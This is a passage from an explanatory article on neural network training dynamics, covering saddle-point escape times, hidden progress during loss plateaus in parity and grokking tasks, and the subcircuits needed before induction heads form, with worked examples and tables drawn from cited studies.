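In the two-weight network, the wait before the jump grows logarithmically as the start gets smaller, so a start a thousand times smaller only doubled the wait in the table. With more layers, a smaller start can lengthen the wait far more. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how much longer the wait becomes when the first r layers start with small weights, of size ε, and the other layers start at ordinary size.

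A chain of single weights shows where the law comes from. The gradient on each small weight contains the product of the other r − 1 small weights. If they all have the same size w, then near the start

dw/dt ≈ κΓw^(r−1)

Here κ is the product of the remaining, ordinary weights and Γ measures how strongly the input correlates with the target. With one small layer, the growth rate doesn't depend on w at all. With two it is proportional to w, which gives the exponential growth of the earlier example. With three it is proportional to w², which is tiny when w is tiny. For κΓ = 1, the time for w to grow to 0.2 is:

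| Small layers (r) | Start at ε = 0.01 | Start at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 95 | 995 |
| 4 | about 5,000 | about 500,000 |

The number of small layers also changes the shape of the growth. With two, every doubling of w takes the same time, but with three, starting from 0.001, the first doubling takes 500 time units, about half of the total wait, and the last, from 0.1 to 0.2, takes 5. Extrapolating a steady exponential trend in an internal strength such as w would therefore predict the jump well with two layers but much too late with three.

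Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same law holds for fully connected networks with smooth nonlinear functions between the layers. Up to constant factors, the time to escape the initial plateau is

1/Γ for r = 1

(1/Γ) · ln(1/ε) for r = 2

(1/Γ) · ε^−(r−2) for r ≥ 3

The total number of layers changes only the constant. A ten-layer network with two small layers has a logarithmic wait, just as a two-layer network does.

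The proof requires gradient flow on the squared error, a single output, and a nonlinear function that passes through zero with a positive slope, such as tanh, GELU or SiLU. The initial weights must also give the network a small positive overlap with the target. Finally, Γ, the length of the vector E[yx], must be greater than zero. This vector is the average product of the target y and the input x, so the target must have some linear correlation with the input. A parity of two or more random bits has none, because knowing any single bit doesn't help predict the answer. A network that learns parity may still leave its plateau, but by a different mechanism and on a different timescale.

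Γ can be small even when the target depends strongly on the input, because the contributions of different features add as vectors and can cancel. When Rawal and DeWeese turned two features towards cancellation, the escape time grew as 1/Γ predicts. Across a set of these cases, Γ predicted the escape time with an average error of 0.8%, compared with 49% when they used the sum of the features' separate strengths. They also tested the law on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). For each kind of test, they set the unknown constant using one MNIST condition and closely predicted the other results, including those on CIFAR-10. The predictions also held when they replaced gradient flow with ordinary gradient steps or random batches.

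When a target has several features, their linear parts grow together in fixed proportions in these networks, so the features don't each produce a separate first jump. The earlier example had two separate drops only because each feature had its own pair of weights.

### From one saddle point to the next

The law covers only the first escape. When a network starts with small weights, its loss curve often has several plateaus separated by sharp drops. The usual explanation is saddle-to-saddle learning, in which training leaves one saddle point, approaches another where the network computes a somewhat more complex function, stays near it for a while, and then leaves again.

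In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) show that such a saddle point can have some active neurons and others whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. These two kinds of weight depend on each other as a and b did. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, changing its incoming weights has no effect on the output. Kumar and Haupt prove that a network started close enough to such a point stays near it for a long time. The weights of the inactive neurons remain small but settle into a particular direction. Kumar and Haupt also observed in experiments, but did not prove, that the network then left the saddle point and came close to another of the same type with more active neurons.

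Their earlier work also supports the depth law. It covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive factor c multiplies the output by c^L, including L-layer networks with ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. When all the weights start at scale δ, they stay at that scale for a time of at least order δ^−(L−2). Rawal and DeWeese found the same exponent for three or more layers when every layer starts small, but their proof excludes ReLU.

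Rawal and DeWeese point to two further theories of successive jumps. Kunin and colleagues (2025) propose alternating gradient flows for two-layer networks with small initial weights. In this theory, neurons first align slowly with a feature of the data, and then their weights grow rapidly and the loss drops. The theory predicts the order, timing and size of the jumps. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extend the saddle-to-saddle account to linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. They explain the progression from simple to complex functions as movement between invariant manifolds, which are sets of parameter values that gradient flow cannot leave once it is exactly on them. The single point a = b = 0 in the two-weight network is one such set.

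These theories make it less likely that the plateaus are peculiar to linear networks. But according to Kumar and Haupt, the formal results on the whole sequence of jumps cover only linear networks and two-layer nonlinear networks on particular kinds of data. Nobody has proved that training moves from saddle to saddle throughout in deeper nonlinear networks.

### What limits the result

The wait depends on both a and b starting small. If a starts at 1 and b at 0.001, b receives a strong gradient immediately and the loss falls from the first step. Very large initial weights hardly move during training, so the network behaves much like a model with one layer. A network whose layers all start at ordinary strength therefore needn't have the plateau that the depth law describes.

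Circuits made of attention heads are a partial exception, because a long context can give them the weak start that other circuits get from small weights. In the model of Zucchet and colleagues, the signal is weak because attention is spread evenly over many tokens, and transformers generally do start with nearly uniform attention. The plateau remained in their check with random batches, which used a starting matrix of ordinary size.

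The tasks are also simple. Each has one rule to learn and a fixed data distribution, while a language model learns many things at once, so its overall loss can hide a plateau or a jump in one circuit. Other circuits may also change the signal that this circuit receives, in which case its growth rate wouldn't stay fixed during the plateau.

A more basic objection is that a model with one or two variables may not describe a network with billions of parameters. With so many directions available, the loss may be able to fall along some of them from the start, and the noise of random batches may push the network off a saddle point long before slow exponential growth would. In the limit of very wide networks under certain scalings, the parameters stay so close to their initial values that the plateau disappears. Rawal and DeWeese argue against the objection for the networks they study. In their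 theorem, width affects only the constant factor, and growth along a single direction controls the escape. Zucchet and colleagues similarly found that adding heads to their transformer lengthened the wait only slightly. But the theorem applies only close to the saddle point, and for a function such as tanh with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, that region must be much smaller than 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, that means well below 0.01. Neither paper tests a large language model, so the objection remains open for those models.

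Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes real training as a noisy sequence of finite steps in which the data, the learning rate and the optimizer's internal scaling all change over time, so it isn't steady in the mathematical sense either. Doubling the learning rate during the plateau would make the two-weight network's jump happen sooner, as the doubled growth rate did for the two invented heads. The equations prove that a jump doesn't require a trigger, but they can't rule one out in a particular run. The growth they describe follows a continuous path, whereas in a first-order transition one solution replaces a separate one.

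## Does anything improve inside the network while the loss is flat?

For the two-weight network, the equations were enough to reveal progress that didn't show up in the loss. When a network is too complicated to solve on paper, researchers have to measure something other than the loss and rule out the possibility that the circuit appears through a lucky training step rather than gradual progress.

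### Parity and the random-search hypothesis

In a parity task, the input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network must learn which k bits determine the label. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this task, with new random examples at every step so there was nothing to memorize. Fifteen designs, from single neurons to wide two-layer networks, solved it for inputs of up to 30 bits, with up to four of them relevant. At the best learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps. In nearly all the designs, the error stayed close to 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. The exceptions were wide two-layer networks with a polynomial activation function, whose error fell steadily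 from the start.

Random search was a serious explanation for the plateau because, in a parity task, the product of the wrong bits matches the label exactly half the time, even if two of the three bits are right. Someone guessing triples would therefore get no useful feedback until they found the correct one. Noise from random batches might move a network's weights just as blindly, in which case the network would make no progress during the plateau. Total training time couldn't show whether this was happening, because the number of subsets to search grows roughly as nᵏ, and the observed times also grew as a power of n that increased with k.

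### The Fourier gap

Gradient steps can do better than guessing because the gradient responds to all the bits at once. Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that adds up the bits, all with weight 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The loss is minus the product of the label y and the output. The first gradient step then changes the weight of bit i in proportion to the average of

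y · xᵢ · m(x)

where m(x) is 1 if the sum of the bits is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. If bit i is relevant, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. The function m is a majority vote, which correlates more strongly with the shorter product.

For five bits and the label x₁x₂, the average is 0.1875 for each of the two relevant bits and −0.0625 for each of the other three. The first step therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the others, although this neuron cannot compute the parity by itself. The earlier theory of escape from a plateau required a linear correlation between input and target. Parity has no such correlation, but the neuron's nonlinearity makes the first step treat the relevant bits differently from the others.

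Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between the two kinds of correlation a Fourier gap. A function has a gap of γ at the relevant set of k bits if its correlation with every product of k − 1 of those bits is larger, in absolute value, by at least γ than its correlation with any product of all k and one other bit. In the example, γ is 0.125 before any noise. For the majority vote, γ shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2). Detecting a difference of γ takes about 1/γ² random examples, so finding the relevant bits takes about n^(k−1). The signal is present from the first step but is so weak that the network has to accumulate it over many batches.

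The researchers proved that a two-layer network can learn parity in this way. Their proof requires specially chosen starting weights and batches of about nᵏ examples, large enough that the relevant bits already stand out after one step. In the experiments, training also worked with ordinary starting weights and a single example per batch. Nobody has proved that the gap is large enough in those cases, but Barak and colleagues measured it during training and found it close to the gap for a majority vote.

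They also analysed a network that produces a plateau with no randomness during training. It divides the input into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums together. Under gradient flow, only the relevant weights change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With three blocks and all weights starting at 1, a relevant weight follows

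w(t) = 1 / (1 − t)

Suppose each block has 10,000 bits. The irrelevant bits add noise of typical size 100, so a relevant weight of 10, reached at t = 0.9, has little effect on the sign of the sum. The error doesn't fall to 49% until about t = 0.97, and it reaches zero just before t = 1. For three or more relevant bits, Barak and colleagues proved that the share of training spent above 49% error approaches 100% as the blocks grow.

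### How the training times count against random search

The training times of many separate runs are also hard to explain by random search. A program that guessed at random among 19,600 triples would need a median of about 13,600 guesses, but 1% of its runs would succeed within the first 200. Barak and colleagues trained a million networks and saw no successes near the start of training.

They then trained networks from the same starting weights on different random batches. These runs took similar amounts of time, while runs from different starting weights differed much more. If training were a random search driven by batch noise, changing the batches should have had a larger effect. Widening the network should also have sped up a random search in proportion to the width, but the benefit of extra width levelled off. On larger problems, training times eventually rose faster with n than the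 power law fitted to small problems, which wouldn't happen with exhaustive search either.

These results don't show what was improving during the plateau, so the researchers tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, max|wₜ − w₀|. It rose gradually while the error was flat and distinguished these runs from training on noise. This is a progress measure, a quantity computed from the network's internals that changes gradually as a circuit forms.

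### Three phases of grokking

When Barak and colleagues reused a limited set of parity examples instead of drawing new ones, the networks grokked. For modular addition, researchers have worked out in detail what happens during the delay before generalization.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Each gradient step used the whole training set, which was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, so one step was also one epoch (one pass through the data). The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000. An unusual batch can't have caused the jump in test accuracy, because the batch never changed.

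The researchers first worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a frequency, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does with the standard identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the matching one for the sine. For each candidate answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is exactly 1 when c is the correct sum. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score 0.998, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the correct answer.

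Nanda and colleagues tested this description by removing parts of the computation. When they kept only the components of the outputs that the algorithm uses, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the directions in the last hidden layer that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess among 113 answers.

They turned these deletions into two progress measures and applied them to earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies and a constant term remain in the output, and it measures how well the new circuit would do alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed, and it measures how well the network can still do by memorization.

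| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, training and test loss were both flat, but the network gradually came to rely on the five frequencies even for pairs it had memorized. The sum of the squared weights fell over the same period, so Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drove the change. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization.

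Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup because the memorizing circuit interferes until then. Both circuits raise the score of the same answer on a training pair, but the memorizing circuit can raise the score of a wrong answer on a new pair. Suppose it adds 10 to the wrong answer at first, while the new circuit adds nothing to the correct one. If these contributions change to 7 and 6, the network still answers wrongly, even though most of the necessary change has happened. It answers correctly once the new circuit's contribution is larger, and if the contributions are similar for most new pairs, most of the answers change at about the same time. Removing the memorized solution cannot fully explain the jump, though, because the restricted loss also changes course at the start of cleanup and continues to fall, so the new circuit was still improving.

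### Why the general solution replaces the memorized one

Once the training loss is almost zero, it is not obvious why a network should change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the two circuits differ in efficiency, meaning how large an output score a circuit can produce from weights of a given size. Training minimizes

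cross-entropy loss + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of weight decay. Higher scores for correct answers lower the first term, but larger weights raise the second. Moving weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one can reduce the total even when every training answer is already correct.

The fall in test loss is delayed if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues demonstrated this with two fixed lookup tables, a general one that was correct on all inputs and a memorizing one that was correct only on the training set. Each table's strength was the product of two trainable numbers, as in the two-weight network, and a low starting value made the general table's strength grow slowly. The simulation produced the usual grokking curves. When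 they made the general table less efficient than the memorizing one, its strength never grew and the test loss stayed high. When both tables were learned at the same speed, the test loss fell without a delay.

The theory also predicts a critical dataset size, below which memorizing should be more efficient than computing the sum. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a circuit that computes the sum does not. Varma and colleagues confirmed the first pattern in networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, and the second in networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm.

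They then predicted that a network could lose an ability it had already acquired, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs until the networks answered perfectly, then continued training on only a subset of those pairs. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The subset size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of weight decay.

They expected that some networks trained close to the critical dataset size might end up with a mixture of both circuits. In at least six of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, accuracy rose late and only to a partial level, such as 83%. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs or passed through several plateaus before generalizing fully.

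The account relies on weight decay, yet other researchers have observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also tends to produce efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. They also note that their explanation covers runs without the sudden loss spikes that others had proposed as a cause of grokking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also analyses grokking without weight decay, in a simplified setting where the starting weights, signal strength, regularization and ratio of examples to dimensions jointly determine whether and when grokking occurs.

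### What sets the length of the delay

The amount of training data strongly affects how soon a network generalizes. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and fitted a power law to the time they took to generalize. Networks generalized about four times as fast when the data was doubled, but only 1.2 times as fast when the width was doubled. The power law leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained.

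The role of the weight norm is more controversial, because the norm could either control the delay or merely change alongside it. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), the norm rose during memorization, then fell under weight decay, and the networks generalized when it reached a nearly constant value. To test whether the networks needed that value, the researchers rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level. These are the results for addition modulo 59.

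| Held norm, relative to its usual value at grokking | Median steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks could generalize at all four levels, so the usual value isn't a required threshold. But each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the wait over most of this range. No run at the highest level generalized within 20,000 steps, so stopping there might have made generalization at that level look impossible. Rescaling the weights only once and then letting them change freely moved the onset by no more than about 15%.

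Larger weights also produce larger output scores. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, separates the two effects by dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss. Holding the norm 15% above its usual value made the delay 3.4 times as long. Bringing the scores back to their usual size while the norm stayed high removed 83% of the added delay for one modulus and 89% for another, which suggests that the norm affects the delay mostly through the size of the scores.

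Large scores probably slow learning because they make the network almost certain of its training answers. If there are two possible answers and the correct one scores higher by s, the network gives the wrong one a probability of about e^(−s), and the gradient is proportional to that probability. Increasing the difference from 8 to 10 makes the gradient about seven times smaller. This explanation applies to the cross-entropy loss. With a squared-error loss, raising the norm still lengthened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, but Truong could not attribute that effect to the size of the scores.

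The result may not carry over to ordinary transformers. In a transformer with layer normalization, holding the norm of one group of weights at a higher level delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. Truong and colleagues also cite work by Golechha, who found grokking on images and film reviews while the norm was increasing. They didn't intervene on the trigonometric circuit itself, so they can't say whether a lower norm helps build it or only helps it prevail.

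### Attention during the plateau

An induction head has to learn where to attend, and neither parity nor modular addition shows how a network does this. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studies it with a moving-window sum. The input is a list of 16 numbers from 1 to 16. The correct output repeats the first number and then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. For an input that begins 5, 9, 14, the output begins 5, 14, 6.

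They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on new examples at every step. To solve the task, the head must attend to the first number for the first output and to the two relevant numbers for each later one. The attention progress measure is the share of all attention, in absolute value, that falls on these correct positions:

progress = (sum of |Aᵢⱼ| over correct pairs) / (sum of |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs)

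Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention from position i to position j. Absolute values are necessary because the researchers used linear attention, whose weights can be negative. They chose it to rule out vanishing gradients, a known problem in ordinary attention, as the cause of the plateau. They found similar results with ordinary attention.

The measure rose from nearly zero to nearly 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss barely fell.

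Early in the plateau, the network had also learned a partial solution, copying the first number correctly but failing on the sums. On multi-digit addition, the partial solution was to predict the leading digit, which is always 0 or 1. In the rest of the output, the network tended to repeat tokens. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its output tokens matched the next one. The vectors at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. Both the repetition and the collapse began to recede before the loss dropped.

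To test whether attention caused the plateau, researchers multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying it by 10 from the first step made the network learn sooner and reduced the peak similarity to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau, the repetition and the collapse.

They also took parts from a fully trained network, froze them, and trained everything else from a random start. The plateau almost disappeared when the frozen parts were attention and the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens). It remained when they froze only the MLP, the block of ordinary neurons that follows attention. It also remained when they froze the embeddings and the output layer, so the benefit of the first combination must have come largely from attention.

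These interventions are stronger evidence than the waiting times of Zucchet and colleagues because they change attention directly, but they don't fully test the feedback account. In Zucchet and colleagues' equations, starting with a finished transformation matrix would also shorten the wait, from about 5,100 to about 500 for 512 tokens of 64 dimensions. The closest counterpart to that matrix in the moving-window network is the part of the attention layer that determines what information a head copies. Gopalani and Hu didn't test a finished version of that part on its own, only together with finished attention. They also leave open why attention is slow to learn.

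Gopalani and Hu found some of the same symptoms in language models. They gave 100 science questions to early checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and compared the internal vectors for eight generated tokens. The vectors collapsed within a few training steps, as their average similarity rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9. Many of Pythia's answers were just one token repeated, such as a line break. OLMo-2, with 7 billion parameters, also showed the collapse, with a similarity of about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu didn't measure attention progress in either model family, so they haven't shown that the language models were building a particular circuit while their outputs were repetitive.

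### Does internal progress make the jump inevitable?

In all the successful runs, the network changed internally before its behaviour improved. This doesn't show that every network with such changes will improve, because the researchers usually started with a network that had learned the task and looked back at its earlier states. To find out how often internal progress happens without a later improvement in behaviour, they would also need to study networks in which a circuit began to form and then stalled.

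Varma and colleagues showed that the outcome can depend on training conditions even after a circuit has formed. In their ungrokking experiments, networks with perfect test accuracy lost a complete circuit when trained further on a smaller dataset. A smaller dataset could presumably also stop a half-built circuit from taking over. The runs that ended at partial accuracy are further evidence that the general circuit can grow without fully replacing the memorized solution, at least within the training time used.

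Stable conditions make the inference safer. For the idealized parity network under gradient flow, the equations and starting weights determine the whole path, so the jump must follow. The transformer that learned modular addition trained on a fixed batch, so new data could not cause an unexpected change, but nobody has derived its path in advance.

### Measures built in hindsight

Another problem is that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints, as Barez and colleagues note. Nanda and colleagues could compute the restricted loss at epoch 5,000 only because they knew which five frequencies the network would use at the end. Varma and colleagues suggest that the random starting weights influence which frequencies a network ends up using, so the frequencies from one run may be useless for the next.

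Choosing a measure in this way can make random drift look like steady progress. Suppose the strengths of 56 frequencies drift at random from zero, with no tendency to grow, and a researcher selects the five that are strongest after T steps. If one of them ends at strength x, its expected strength at step t is xt/T. The average of many such curves would therefore rise in a straight line.

Random drift is a poor explanation of the restricted loss, because stronger frequencies alone don't produce correct sums. Their sines and cosines also have to combine correctly, even for pairs the network has never seen. The rise in excluded loss indicates that the network had begun to depend on those frequencies. For attention, the interventions provide a check that doesn't rely on the shape of a curve. The correct attention pattern also follows from the task, so Gopalani and Hu could have written it down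 before training, which nobody can do for an unknown ability of a language model.

Some measures require less knowledge of what the network will learn, but they are less informative. The largest weight change in the parity networks can be computed without knowing the relevant bits, but it doesn't identify them. The sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation in modular addition, but weight decay can shrink weights even when no general circuit is forming. Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones. This concentration rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping.

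Even a measure that tracks the right circuit may not predict when the jump will happen. In modular addition, the restricted loss describes the new circuit, but the timing of the jump also depends on how strong the memorized solution still is. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general criterion for predicting when the transition will happen. A fair test of a forecast would have to use only information available before the transition.

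## Which parts must be in place before an induction head can form?

Researchers already know which computations an induction head needs, so they can supply one of them from the first training step and see whether the jump comes earlier, becomes smoother or disappears. This gives better evidence about each part's role than measuring a training run without intervening.

### Access to the previous token

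An induction head normally gets its information about preceding tokens from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that this information was available within a single layer. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B … A, suppose the query from the second A scores 10 against the key of A and 0 against every other key. With s = 0.2, the first A's position scores 2 and B's position scores 8. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so B's position receives about 400 times as much attention as the first A's.

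With these "smeared keys", one-layer models developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models largely lack. Models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual.

This is causal evidence because the researchers changed the architecture and had predicted the effect. If induction heads were just one of several major causes of in-context learning, only part of the improvement should have shifted in time. The one-layer model's improvement also can't come from a general ability to combine heads across layers, which the researchers suggested might explain everything that changes in the window, because that model has no second layer.

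The architecture change made less difference in larger models, and Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence there as weak. According to Barez and colleagues, the transition in the deeper models came earlier but still happened. Waiting for a previous-token head to form can therefore explain only part of the plateau.

### Three strengths that depend on one another

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) studied the rest of the delay before an induction head forms, using a small classification task. Each input was a list of eight items, each followed by its label, and then a target item whose label the network had to predict from 32 possibilities. Many sequences used new kinds of item with randomly assigned labels, so the network had to find the matching item in the list. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier made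 of ordinary neurons.

Accuracy on new items rose slowly and then jumped to nearly 100%. During the slow phase, the network learned to guess among the eight labels in the list, which raised the chance of a correct answer from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The probability of predicting a label from the list and the total attention from the target to all the labels both rose in this phase. The attention patterns that define an induction head, from each label to the item before it and from the target to the correct label, appeared only at the jump.

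Reddy tested whether the early changes were necessary by replacing the attention layers with a model that had only three adjustable attention strengths. One controlled attention to the previous token, one controlled matching, and one controlled how much the target attended to labels in general. The jump still occurred, even when Reddy fixed the third strength at zero, so it did not depend on the earlier increase in attention to labels. With only the two parameters of an induction head and the classifier, the model still reproduced how the data affected the balance between memorizing labels and reading them from the list.

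Learning to guess a label from the list seems to matter more. Reddy removed the benefit of guessing by using only eight labels, all of which appeared in every list. Only two of six runs then learned to use the list properly, and the other four slowly converged to a worse solution.

A simplified formula for the loss explains both the jump and these failures. Let p be the strength of attention to the previous token, m the strength of matching, and r how well the classifier reads a label from the vector it receives. With N items in the list and L possible labels,

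y = m · e^p / (e^p + N)

z = r · (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

z′ = r · e^y / (e^y + 2N)

loss = ln[1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′)]

The fraction in the first line is the share of a label's attention that goes to the item before it. The resulting y is the correct label's attention score in the second layer. In the final output, z is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the list, and z′ is its lead over labels that aren't in the list.

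The three strengths are nested, since p acts only through m, and m acts only through r. For N = 8 and L = 32, with 5, 10 and 20 as illustrative finished values of p, m and r, the formula gives these losses:

| Parts in place | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.47 |
| Previous-token attention and matching | 3.47 |
| Reading only | 2.73 |
| Reading and previous-token attention | 2.73 |
| Reading and matching | 1.03 |
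| All three | 0.00 |

Even a complete attention circuit doesn't help if the classifier can't use its output. Matching helps even without a specialized previous-token head, because uniform attention already gives each label a little information about the item before it.

All three strengths start at zero, and at that point only r receives a gradient, so training begins at the output end of the circuit. The slope for r is (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)), or about 0.04. Matching (m) receives no gradient until r is above zero, and previous-token attention (p) receives none until m is above zero. The slow growth of r eventually brings the network to what Reddy calls a cliff in the loss, where m and p grow quickly because each acts through an exponential.

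When L = N, the initial slope for r is also zero, so the starting point is a saddle point. One path from it leads to the induction head and another to the worse solution. Reddy notes that the slow phase may be unnecessary in language models that use the same vectors for input and output tokens, because their output stage can read labels from the beginning.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar reduction in a network with 19 combined parameters, three of which made up the induction head. When the researchers trained only those three, the head emerged just as before or slightly sooner, so the other 16 did not help it form.

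### Supplying the parts during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues intervened on a full attention network in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. In their task, the input is two images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, each followed by one of five labels, and then a query image of one of the two characters. The labels are assigned at random in each sequence, so memorizing a character's label doesn't help. The network first reached the 50% accuracy plateau described earlier.

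The researchers used a method they call clamping. At every training step, they overwrote a chosen intermediate result with its ideal value and trained everything else by gradient descent. Clamping shows how the absence of one part affects the learning of the others, whereas removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on the head at that point, as Barez and colleagues note.

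Singh and colleagues expected a circuit of several parts to behave like a product of several strengths. In the earlier chain of small weights, each added weight made the wait much longer. In their own model, which multiplied three vectors, fixing one vector at its final value shortened the plateau, and fixing two removed it. They looked for the same pattern in the transformer, using only one of its second-layer heads.

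| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar plateau and jump |
| First layer (attending to the previous token and copying it forward) | Matching and copying to the output | Jump lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying to the output | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a jump lasting about 50,000 iterations |
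| First layer and copying to the output | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying to the output | Smooth decline |

From these results, the researchers identified three subcircuits: one in the first layer that attends to the previous token and copies it forward, one that matches the induction head's query to the resulting keys, and one that copies the label the head finds to the output. When two of these were supplied, the third improved more or less smoothly, but any two that had to develop together still produced a jump. No run left only the first layer to learn, so its smooth growth is inferred from the pattern in the other runs.

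Supplying the ideal first layer also made the task easier, because the researchers kept the original and copied tokens separate, whereas a normal network adds them together in one vector. A jump still occurred, which strengthens the conclusion that matching and copying hold each other back.

They clamped intermediate results because experiments with transplanted weights were misleading. When they froze first-layer weights from a trained network, the second layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random seed. The second layer has to read the first layer's information from the right place in the vector, and that place depends on the seed. The same problem may affect the transplants by Gopalani and Hu described earlier. A trained block of neurons may have failed to shorten their plateau partly because the new embeddings encoded its inputs differently from the ones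 it was trained with.

### Copying as well as matching

Most earlier work focused on how an induction head finds the right position and treated copying as easy. The clamping results show that copying can also delay the jump. With more possible labels, copying took longer to learn while matching did not, and the jump usually came later. With more kinds of character, matching took longer instead.

Copying was still imperfect at the end of training. When given perfect attention in the finished network, most individual heads improved but still made many mistakes. The strongest head made only 58 errors on the 78,400 training sequences.

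A partner can help before it is fully formed. In another set of runs, the researchers fixed one head's attention at various strengths, measured as attention to the correct label minus attention to the other label. With perfect attention, the loss declined smoothly. Weaker attention made the decline slower, and when the head attended to both labels equally, the usual plateau and jump returned. When the head attended only to the wrong label, the decline was smooth again, because the network learned to solve the task with a different circuit, which copied both labels and subtracted the wrong one.

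These experiments also show that progress measures can be misleading. Singh and colleagues tested copying in an ordinary run by giving the head perfect attention at each checkpoint, but only during the test. Copying improved in a jump by this measure, whereas it improved smoothly when the head had perfect attention throughout training. The jump probably came from the wait for useful attention to develop, but someone who saw only that measure could easily conclude that copying itself is learned abruptly.

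No particular head was essential. The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and the strongest could solve 98% of the sequences by itself. Without it, the other seven together did about as well. Each of the eight could also learn the task as the only active head in its layer, though the jump came later than in the full network. The first layer had three previous-token heads, which fed the induction heads in overlapping combinations. The precondition is therefore that some head performs each computation. The main findings about subcircuits held for five starting seeds.

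### From single tokens to pairs

In Reddy's task, an incomplete solution helped the network reach the complete one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found signs that an incomplete solution hindered the network in a different task. They trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Each sequence had its own random probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the context.

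The best estimate uses pairs of adjacent tokens. If token i has appeared Nᵢ times with a successor, and token j followed it cᵢⱼ times, then with k possible tokens

P(j follows i) = (cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

For example, take the sequence 1 2 1 2 1 2 1. Every earlier 1 was followed by a 2, so the formula gives an 80% probability that the next token is a 2. A network that only counted single tokens would give a probability of about 43%, because three of the seven tokens are 2s.

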